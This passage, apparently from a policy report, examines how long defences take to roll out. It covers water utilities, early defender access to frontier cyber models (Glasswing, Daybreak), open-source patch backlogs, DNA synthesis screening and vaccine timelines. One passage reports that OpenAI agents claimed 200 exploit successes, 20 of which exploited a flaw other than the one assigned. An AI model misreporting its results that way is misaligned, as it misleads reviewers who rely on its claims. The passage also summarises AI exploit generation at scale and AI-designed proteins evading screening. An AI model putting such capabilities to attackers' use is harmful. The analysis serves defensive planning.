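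Protecting a whole sector takes far longer than protecting one utility, even when the measures themselves are quick. Between November 2023 and January 2024, attackers compromised at least 75 controllers of the make used at Aliquippa, mostly because of default or missing passwords. Public warnings followed. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements. The attacks of July 2026 again relied on poorly protected connections.

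TechRadar reported on 17 November 2026, more than three months after those attacks, that Securin could still reach 791 controllers of one Rockwell model over the internet, though some may not belong to water utilities. About seven in ten exposed units of this model used mobile networks, often through modems that contractors had installed, sometimes without recording them. A utility can't disconnect a modem it doesn't know about, so someone may have to scan for it from outside and then call the owner.

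Three years after the Aliquippa attack, the water sector had still not finished work that a single utility could do in a month or two. At the present pace, a government that wanted 90% of water systems to complete even the quick measures should allow several years.

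## Whether giving defenders early access to AI closes the gap

Software makers and utilities usually start building a defence after someone warns them. When tests find dangerous cyber capabilities in a model, defenders may be able to prepare faster, because the same model can find the flaws they need to fix. If the developer gives defenders access months before attackers have anything comparable, defenders can use the model to begin repairs.

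How much time this saves depends on which steps the model speeds up. For a single flaw, the defensive lead time is

L = time to find + time to validate + time to repair + time to install

A skilled researcher might need weeks to find a serious flaw, while a model can find one in hours, so early access cuts the first term, the time needed to find flaws, to almost nothing. It helps less with the other three terms, because the person running the model often controls none of them.

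The number of flaws also matters. If a model finds 20 a day and the maintainers can repair three, the backlog grows by 17 a day, and a model that finds more flaws makes it grow faster.

### Who gets early access

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that it did not name, then IBM in May and about 150 others in June. The launch partners received the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, and independent bug-bounty researchers did not get access.

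OpenAI lets people apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which allows approved users to use its models for security work with fewer refusals. The scheme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added stricter levels of verification, as described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now part of Daybreak, a wider programme that OpenAI launched in May and divided into two tiers in August. Both dates are from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

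| Programme | Who can get in | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations that pass OpenAI's review | Several general models with fewer refusals |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses only | Specialised cyber models, and the strongest general models with fewer refusals |

An individual who wants Blue needs a paid subscription, a verified identity and a physical security key for signing in. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, and it does not approve everyone who completes the checks. Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Blue members get the same refusals as any other customer on Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, which are OpenAI's strongest general models.

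### What became of 37,966 findings

The most detailed public record of results covers open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by an outside security firm | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real by that firm | 6,009 | 15.8% |
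| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

Not every finding passes through every stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted far fewer fixes. He used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of coded entries that lets outsiders check later disclosures against what Anthropic claimed to have found. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reported 217 entries marked as fixed and called the result "a staggering failure". The percentage fixed depends heavily on which totals one uses.

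| Count of fixes | Share of all 37,966 candidates | Share of findings reported or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 (ledger) | 0.6% | About 4% of 5,083 |
| 629 (dashboard) | 1.7% | About 12% of 5,087 |

Measuring fixed flaws as a share of all candidates makes the programme look worse than it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude found, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported, so the share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a better measure of how they are coping.

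The count of 217 is probably also too low. Garrity's own records credit Anthropic with 442 entries in the official catalogue of software flaws, and such entries usually appear with a fix. He also reports that only 15 fixes were added to the ledger between September and November. Over the same period, the dashboard total rose by 208, from 421. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had quoted the 421 figure in September and pointed out that the two records disagreed. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic about the November criticism and had received no answer by publication.

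Anthropic defines a duplicate in its ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings, but Garrity treats the more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic delayed reporting them. His September article supports this worry better, because it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Neither count includes what Glasswing members fixed in their own products. According to Anthropic, by May Palo Alto Networks had put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Hexaware's *Mythos Measured* (2026) traces all 271 of Mozilla's Firefox fixes to a single evaluation with Mythos.

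Even on the higher count, the queue of unpatched flaws in open-source software is growing. By 22 May maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) preserved. By November that share had doubled to 12%, but the number still unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days Anthropic added about 21 reports a day and maintainers completed about three fixes a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the queue, even if no new reports arrived.

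### The work that falls to maintainers

The first bottleneck was validation. On 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic responded with the OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Maintainers get findings sooner this way, but they also have to check them.

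Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, but only for findings that outside firms reviewed, and those firms concentrate on the ones that look most serious. The rate also counts real bugs that the maintainer already knew about or will decline to fix. VulnCheck links the curl reports to the OSS Scanner, which relies on maintainers to do the checking. These differences help explain why the rate seems impossible to reconcile with curl's results. One project can't establish a general error rate, but a maintainer with results like Stenberg's spends most of the time ruling out reports.

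Maintainers could use severity ratings to decide what to do first if the ratings were reliable. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Duplicate reports also add to maintainers' work. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates, which suggests that some maintainers had received reports of the same bug more than once.

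The Linux kernel's security list now gets five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week, according to daily.dev. Most used to be AI-generated noise, but they now tend to be legitimate, so the maintainers can't ignore them. Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. An article reposted on longform.social attributes this to a shortage of people that has been building for years, because volunteers with day jobs maintain many of the projects that large companies depend on.

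Anthropic's launch funding for Glasswing did little to ease that shortage. It consisted of up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. OpenAI's equivalent effort, *Patch the Planet* (2026), puts more emphasis on repair. Engineers review findings before maintainers see them and help to write the fixes.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

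In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). AI agents first picked out the 7% of the code that an ordinary user can reach and that matters for security. Within 12 hours, a second group of agents had produced 2,308 possible bugs. Other agents triggered 1,724 of them on isolated machines within 30 hours. The system then turned 948 distinct flaws into working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the computer. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each exploited flaw.

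OpenAI found that the hard part was deciding which findings were real and which ones to show maintainers first. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI added an independent check, and its researchers still review every exploit and patch before sending it.

Ten days after the search began, 61 of the 948 flaws (about 6%) had a fix in the main version of Linux, 43 had one in preparation and people were publicly discussing another 299. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that kernel developers had been making progress on their own, so some of the credit belongs to them, and that the model's patches are proposals for maintainers to assess. Ten days is a short time for so many repairs, and OpenAI has since sent hundreds of reports,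 starting with the most serious.

An attacker needs an account on the machine to use any of these flaws, so the flaws alone don't let anyone in from the internet. But an intruder with a stolen low-level login could use them to take over an unpatched computer.

### Comparing firms inside and outside Glasswing

The open-source figures can't show how much large companies gained from early access. Mosk, at Queen Mary University of London, tried to measure that gain by comparing 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded.

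The method subtracts the change in published flaws at the Chinese firms from the change at the Glasswing firms, measured from six months before the launch to six months after. This removes any trend that affects both groups equally. The difference is 0.784 in logarithms, so access is associated with about 120% more published flaws (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2), or roughly 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. The increase was at least as large for high-impact flaws as for the rest, so the extra flaws were not just minor ones.

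Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers rather than choosing firms at random. These companies have big security teams and could have pulled ahead anyway. The Chinese firms are also a poor comparison group. On average they published fewer than one flaw a month before the launch, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad.

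Several checks make a coincidence less likely. When Mosk tested a false launch date one year earlier, the effect vanished. When the comparison included only the 27 better-known Chinese firms, the increase was about 90%.

The increase was smaller, at about 40%, in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. These firms resemble Glasswing's members more closely than the Chinese firms do, and they could buy other American models, so 40% may be closer to what Mythos added to the tools already on sale. But this comparison stops in May, because some of the 26 may have joined in the June expansion. The gap with Chinese firms was also fairly small at that stage, at about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, measured from February. The shorter period therefore probably explains part of the drop from 120% to 40%.

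Firms fixed flaws as quickly as before. For reports from one outside bug-buying programme, the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But these estimates cover only flaws that firms had fixed and published. Glasswing partners reported finding more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month, while the 13 firms published only about 470 extra flaws a month. The two figures cover different sets of organisations, but the gap is large enough to suggest a backlog that the study could not observe.

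The study found no clear fall in attacks. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month dropped by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. Compared with the large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change, staying at around 6.5 a month. The share fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers were not using. Mosk suggests that attacks could fall later, since attackers had probably prepared many of that summer's exploits before the launch. The data also don't show whether customers installed the fixes.

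Garrity similarly observes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and he questions how dangerous the findings are. Attackers exploit about 1% of all published flaws within a few months, so four or five would be typical, but with numbers this small the shortfall could easily be chance.

Organisations outside Glasswing may have benefited indirectly. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many as before in other non-Chinese companies' code. They may have switched to code where they faced less competition from Mythos, though part of the decline in reports about Glasswing firms' code seems to have begun before the launch.

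### Whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix

Early access is most useful if software contains a limited number of serious flaws, because defenders could then remove most of them before attackers catch up. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* cites the security expert Dan Geer, who asked whether software flaws can be counted like frogs in a pond.

So far, better models have kept finding more flaws. OpenAI's October search of Linux found over five times as many flaws of this type as its July search with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though developers had spent three months strengthening the code. After Mozilla had fixed the 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos found, OpenAI found 81 new ones, according to Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* The attacks that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 also relied on a previously unknown flaw.

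That last result is discouraging for early access, because Mozilla had started months earlier with a stronger model. A defender has to find the same flaws that an attacker's model will find, and fixing many others doesn't guarantee that. But an attacker may need to exploit several flaws in sequence, so fixing one of them can be enough to stop the attack.

### The precedent of automated bug-finding

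Kapoor and Narayanan cite older bug-finding tools as a reason for calm. These include fuzzers, which feed malformed input to other software until something crashes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems being tested and their industry paid for much of the tools' development.

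This is a reasonable precedent for expecting AI to favour defenders eventually. It is weaker evidence about the effect of giving them a head start, because anyone could download fuzzers for free. It may also understate the work involved. A crash shows that something is wrong, but a missing permission check looks like normal behaviour until someone who understands the program notices it. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms' disclosures of such complex flaws rose about as much as their disclosures of flaws a machine can verify. Maintainers will have to judge many of the complex ones by hand.

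Kapoor and Narayanan think restricted access might help in the short run, but not for long, because open-weight models follow too closely behind. They describe Glasswing and OpenAI's grants as important but insufficient, and would put more money into defences that work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Toner also expects defence with frontier models to work only partly, and would use the adaptation buffer for wider preparation.

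### Do access limits hold defenders back?

Some security professionals complain that the programmes restrict them while criminals use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Fernholz reports that OpenAI counts its Daybreak participants only in the "thousands". One of them, a security hobbyist named Max Justicz, used Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu Linux, which took him two hours. He thinks OpenAI has since weakened Blue for this kind of work. He also says he gained access by uploading a photo of his driving licence, a check that may be too weak to keep criminals out.

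The complaint about access limits is strongest for defenders without approval, whose models may refuse to examine a flaw that an attacker's model will exploit. But access limits need not put these defenders behind, because they can download the same open-weight models as attackers and use them on their own source code and internal records, which attackers usually lack. The limits do shrink the head start that a restricted model was supposed to give defenders, particularly for the independent researchers who find many of the flaws in other people's software.

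Looser access would also let in more attackers. The case for loosening it is stronger for older models that open-weight models have caught up with, because refusals then stop few criminals but still obstruct defenders.

### Schools, hospitals and small utilities

Most schools and hospitals don't write the software they depend on. A hospital might use a bug-finding model to find a flaw in its scanner software, but only the manufacturer could repair it. The hospital can install fixes, correct unsafe settings and watch for intruders, all of which takes staff. A water utility with one technician also relies on manufacturers for repairs, and has only that person to do the rest.

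Kapoor and Narayanan want experts with AI tools to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, as they already do for technology companies. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for security staff in its programme who work on critical infrastructure such as electricity and water. The company also offers subsidised access, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor use of a model. A small utility would still need someone with time to apply, run the model and act on what it finds.

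Reaching these organisations through their suppliers seems more practical. Approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A school that already buys one of these products could get some protection without applying for anything.

Early access leaves a gap where suppliers are outside the programmes. Attackers exploit flaws in routers and cameras, including those made by the Chinese companies Tenda and TOTOLINK, to build large networks of hijacked devices. Anthropic's terms exclude both companies, so their customers don't benefit from whatever Mythos could have found.

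### When a head start is long enough

Launch partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the April announcement. Their head start lasted about six months if it ended with the release of GLM-5.3 in late August. The table below assumes that the defender finds the flaw on the first day and that attackers start as soon as the open-weight model is released.

| Type of flaw | Lead time after discovery | Time margin |
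|---|---|---|
| In a product that updates itself and has paid engineers | 1 to 2 months (assumed) | +4 to +5 months |
| In shared software, given priority at every stage | 3 to 5 months | +1 to +3 months |
| In shared software, left in the backlog | 1 to 3 years | −6 to −30 months |
| In industrial equipment that needs replacing | Years | Strongly negative |

Early access therefore makes the most difference in the second row, where defenders would otherwise have had to wait for somebody, possibly an attacker, to find the flaw by other means. It also helps a browser maker, provided its engineers can keep up with the findings. For industrial equipment, six months of warning changes little unless the utility uses the time to disconnect the equipment or prepare to run it by hand.

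A prioritised flaw found as late as the fourth month leaves only two or three months before the open-weight model arrives, which is less time than most repairs in shared software take. An unchecked list of candidates is therefore of little use. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic already had 23,019 candidates in May. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and Anthropic had sent at most about 5,000 others directly to maintainers, so more than 10,000 of the May candidates had gone to neither group. Many may be trivial or false, but any serious flaws among them were still in the queue two months after GLM-5.3 became available, and the head start had not yet helped to get them fixed.

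A developer could improve on this without a better model by matching the number of reports to what maintainers can handle. It would check findings first, send the most dangerous ones with a tested patch, and pay people to review them. Even six times November's rate of about three fixes a day would not quite have kept up with the 21 reports arriving each day.

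## How long DNA synthesis screening takes to roll out

Laboratories order custom-made DNA online. Nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires some, so the companies that make it are well placed to notice a harmful project early. Synthesis screening means checking which sequence a customer has ordered and who the customer is. A chatbot can explain a laboratory technique to a novice but can't supply the DNA, so screening may still stop someone after an AI model's safeguards have failed.

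### What suppliers check

A supplier's software compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. His company makes DNA, and he wants the government to regulate it.

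Checking the sequence is cheap, and free software exists for it. Checking the customer costs more because someone has to read publication records and sanctions lists. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check could cost a fifth as much as a small order.

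Suppliers that skip screening save money and deliver faster, while the benefit of screening goes to the public. No known bioweapon has used synthetic DNA, so a supplier can easily regard the risk as someone else's responsibility.

### Does one unscreened supplier undo the rest?

Gammack thinks a single supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, dispute this in a piece published by IFP, a US think tank. They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one.

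A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an illicit buyer tries suppliers at random. Let s be the chance that a supplier stops any one order, which is the share of suppliers that screen multiplied by the share of dangerous orders they catch. Let d be the chance that a refusal ends the whole attempt, because the police step in or the buyer gives up. The chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is

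P = (1 − s) / (1 − s(1 − d))

If refusals have no consequences, d is zero and P equals 1 whenever s is below 1, so Gammack is right that any gap defeats the system. The result changes if half of all refusals end the attempt. The figures below assume this rate, and that suppliers who screen catch 90% of dangerous orders.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
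|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

IFP describes a more detailed model with a similar pattern. In that model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. IFP's goal is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, though it does not consider 80% a special threshold.

The comparison with LoJack holds only if suppliers report the orders they refuse. LoJack led police to the thief, but a buyer whose order is cancelled without a report is free to try again. Reporting refused orders therefore matters about as much as refusing them.

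### From the first US guidance to a binding duty

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system as a series of reactions that began when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a London flat. In 2009, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

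The Department of Health and Human Services then published draft advice, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and received 22 responses. It issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), less than 11 months after the draft, but making the advice mandatory took far longer.

| Date | Step | Years since first guidance |
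|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2010 | Voluntary guidance | 0 |
| October 2023 | Revised guidance, still voluntary | 13.0 |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden orders a screening condition for federal research money | 13.0 |
| 29 April 2024 | White House framework sets out the condition | 13.5 |
| 26 April 2025 | The framework's duties begin | 14.5 |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a revised framework within 90 days | 14.6 |
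| 5 November 2026 | White House issues the replacement | 16.1 |
| October 2027 | The replacement takes full effect | 17.0 |

The 2023 revision extended the advice to customers and to makers of benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the laboratory (ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*). The 2024 framework then required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers to those researchers had to comply from 26 April 2025 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*).

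The government rescinded the order behind the framework in January, before the framework's duties began, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. Nine days after the duties began, a new order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 August 2025, and the replacement arrived 15 months late. In the meantime, suppliers had to plan around a framework that the government had promised to change. According to Rutgers University's advice to its researchers, the old framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when the minimum length for screening would fall from 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) to 50. Eleven days before that date, Ram complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that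 the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised for the stricter standard.

The first binding requirement came 14 and a half years after the first guidance, and the 2026 policy takes full effect 17 years after that guidance. The later date is the better measure of working protection because, under the 2024 framework, a supplier could qualify with its own statement that it complied, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. IFP says independent tests later found that some suppliers who claimed to screen did it badly.

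### What the November 2026 policy covers

The new policy replaces self-certification with outside checks. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and its eligibility for new funding for up to five years.

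The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to start. This is a serious gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant. Certification may also weaken the uncertainty that IFP hopes will deter attackers, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified.

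The timetable looks optimistic. The policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. That puts the last stage around 11 October 2027, and NIST has to write the standards, verify the software and test suppliers by then. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have the money, and the policy makes its duties subject to available funding.

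Only Congress can extend the screening duty to all suppliers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in the Senate on 29 January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to carry out screening, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would cover every supplier that sells to US customers. A narrower bill would have NIST develop technical standards.

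NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027. It suggests giving the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. If the bill passed in March 2027 and the department met that deadline, the rules would appear in March 2028, nearly 17 and a half years after the first guidance. Suppliers would presumably then need time to comply.

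### Benchtop machines

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without ordering it, so the check has to happen inside the machine. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines. The new policy requires them to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The requirement applies to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. This resembles the problem with old industrial controllers, though at an earlier stage. IFP describes the number of benchtop machines in use as small. If that number tripled by 2030 and nobody retired an old machine, a third would still lack the built-in check, or all of them if the rule came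 only after the tripling.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesisers. Sentinel Bio, where they work, is trying to recruit someone to do so.

### Britain, the European Union and the reach of US rules

The UK published guidance in October 2024, 14 years after the first American version. It took effect immediately but is voluntary, so suppliers have no deadline to comply. The British government has since called mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites an estimate that a British mandate would return £3.50 in avoided pandemic harm for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely an engineered pandemic is, which nobody knows.

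The European Commission included screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. The proposal would create legal duties, but only once the European Parliament and national governments agree on a text, which commonly takes well over a year. Even if they agreed in mid-2027 and allowed suppliers no time to adjust, the duties would begin only a few months before the American policy takes full effect.

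American rules may lead foreign suppliers to screen orders before their own governments require it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening without a treaty. One German supplier, for example, told IFP's contributors that it had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants.

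### How many suppliers screen now

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. The IGSC has long said that its members hold about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes, but this is the industry's own figure, and it could be accurate even if many small companies screen nothing. In 2023, Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create biothreats* reported that most companies screened their orders. IFP said in 2026 that voluntary screening had not reached a critical mass of suppliers.

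These statements are compatible if most DNA by volume gets some kind of check but fewer than 80% of suppliers, possibly far fewer, screen well. That is the best estimate the evidence supports. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Its method was controversial, but IFP says several unpublished studies reached the same general conclusion. Readers can't examine those studies, and some of IFP's contributors worked on one of them.

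About 200 companies make gene-length DNA. Roughly a third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. A law that covered only American companies would reach about 50 of them. If every company in all three places complied, coverage would reach 69%, which is past the point where outcomes in IFP's model improve rapidly but short of its target. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces of DNA. Monrad and colleagues think recent technical advances mean that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, so the target may grow while governments are still working towards it.

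### How quickly the software can improve

Updating the software at companies that already screen is much faster. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software did not reliably recognise. The team ran the tests on computers and did not show that the altered proteins would be harmful. According to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times, screening software makers wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

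The work began in late 2023, so finding the weakness and distributing the fix took less than two years. The updated software caught about 97% of the altered sequences that the team judged most likely to still work, but a smaller share of those less likely to work.

The danger may have been smaller than those results imply. IFP reports that when researchers altered a few harmless proteins in a similar way and made them in a laboratory, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. But screening systems will need more updates after this repair. By November 2026, Monrad and colleagues were warning that newer AI agents might make many of these systems inadequate without them.

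The fix went out quickly because a few software makers could write it and send it to customers who already wanted to screen. The team also kept the weakness confidential until the fix was out, which is harder to do with open-source software. A software fix doesn't help with suppliers that have no screening software. In the formula above, s is coverage multiplied by the catch rate, so it can't exceed coverage. If half of suppliers screen, even perfect software stops only half of the orders from an illicit buyer who picks suppliers at random.

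The defence therefore has two lead times. A major repair to the screening software at participating companies takes under two years, and later repairs may take less time now that the companies have done one. Bringing in the companies that don't screen has taken more than 16 years and is not finished.

### Did any test finding speed up the rollout?

Worry about AI sped up the rollout of screening, but the worry came from forecasts. The executive order of October 2023 linked screening to biological risks that AI might make worse, well before any developer announced the biology findings of 2025. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) also presented screening as a way to limit misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. The government had relied on voluntary guidance for 13 years, and the first duties began 18 months after the order.

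It is hard to find a similar effect from the findings themselves. President Trump's May 2025 order came after OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning that February, but before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High in biology. The administration's AI Action Plan came out six days after OpenAI's announcement and supported screening, but officials must have written most of the plan earlier. The deadline for the new framework fell 17 days after the announcement, and the White House missed it by more than a year.

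The findings may have influenced Congress more slowly. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and the leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Two of those AI companies had announced the 2025 findings, so their own tests could well have helped persuade them to sign. But the Senate bill was already four months old when they signed. Hopkins attributes the political momentum to shared concern about national security, support from industry and biosecurity incidents.

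Officials who wanted stronger evidence also had a reason to hesitate. In the largest trial to date of AI help with laboratory work, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks relevant to building a virus. Those given access to mid-2025 AI models had no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks, although they did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the trial, think later trials will probably find a larger effect.

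Monrad and colleagues cite pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra as one reason for revising Sentinel Bio's strategy, which now puts more effort into screening that can withstand AI-assisted evasion. That could improve the software, but it doesn't make unwilling suppliers screen orders.

The new American policy will take full effect about 27 months after OpenAI's finding of July 2025. An open-weight model may have matched ChatGPT agent within 11 months of that finding, by a rough estimate. If attackers need no extra time to adopt the model, the time margin is 11 − 27 = −16 months, and this applies only to purchases by federally funded researchers. If IFP's target of 80% of suppliers is reached at the end of 2030, the margin for that target would be about −54 months.

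The older framework would have done better. Its duties for federally funded purchases began on 26 April 2025, 12 weeks before OpenAI's finding, because the government had acted on a forecast 18 months earlier. Those duties were weaker, though, because they relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

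## How long vaccines, treatments and protective stockpiles take

If someone gets round DNA screening and releases a dangerous pathogen, people will need medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment). Scientists can't make a vaccine until they know which pathogen to target, so most of that work starts after people have fallen ill. Masks and air filters work against unidentified pathogens, so governments can buy them years in advance.

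### From the COVID-19 genome to half the world

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, 11 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak. Vaccine developers then had to choose which part of the virus to imitate, test the candidate vaccine in animals and make enough of it for human trials. Phase I trials test safety in a small group, Phase II trials test doses and measure the immune response, and Phase III trials compare thousands of vaccinated people with others who get a placebo.

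Pfizer and BioNTech were the first to win authorisation from a major Western regulator. The dates up to that authorisation come from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.

| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Design, first animal tests and trial doses | 11 January to 23 April 2020 | 103 days |
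| Early human trials | 23 April to 27 July 2020 | 95 days |
| Phase III trial, filing and UK review | 27 July to 2 December 2020 | 128 days |
| Manufacture, distribution and uptake, until half the world had a first dose | December 2020 to about early November 2021 | About 11 months |

The first three stages add up to 326 days. Reaching half the world's population then took about as long again, and by that time only around 4% of people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX, the scheme meant to supply poorer countries, had too little money to secure early doses and ran into export bans.

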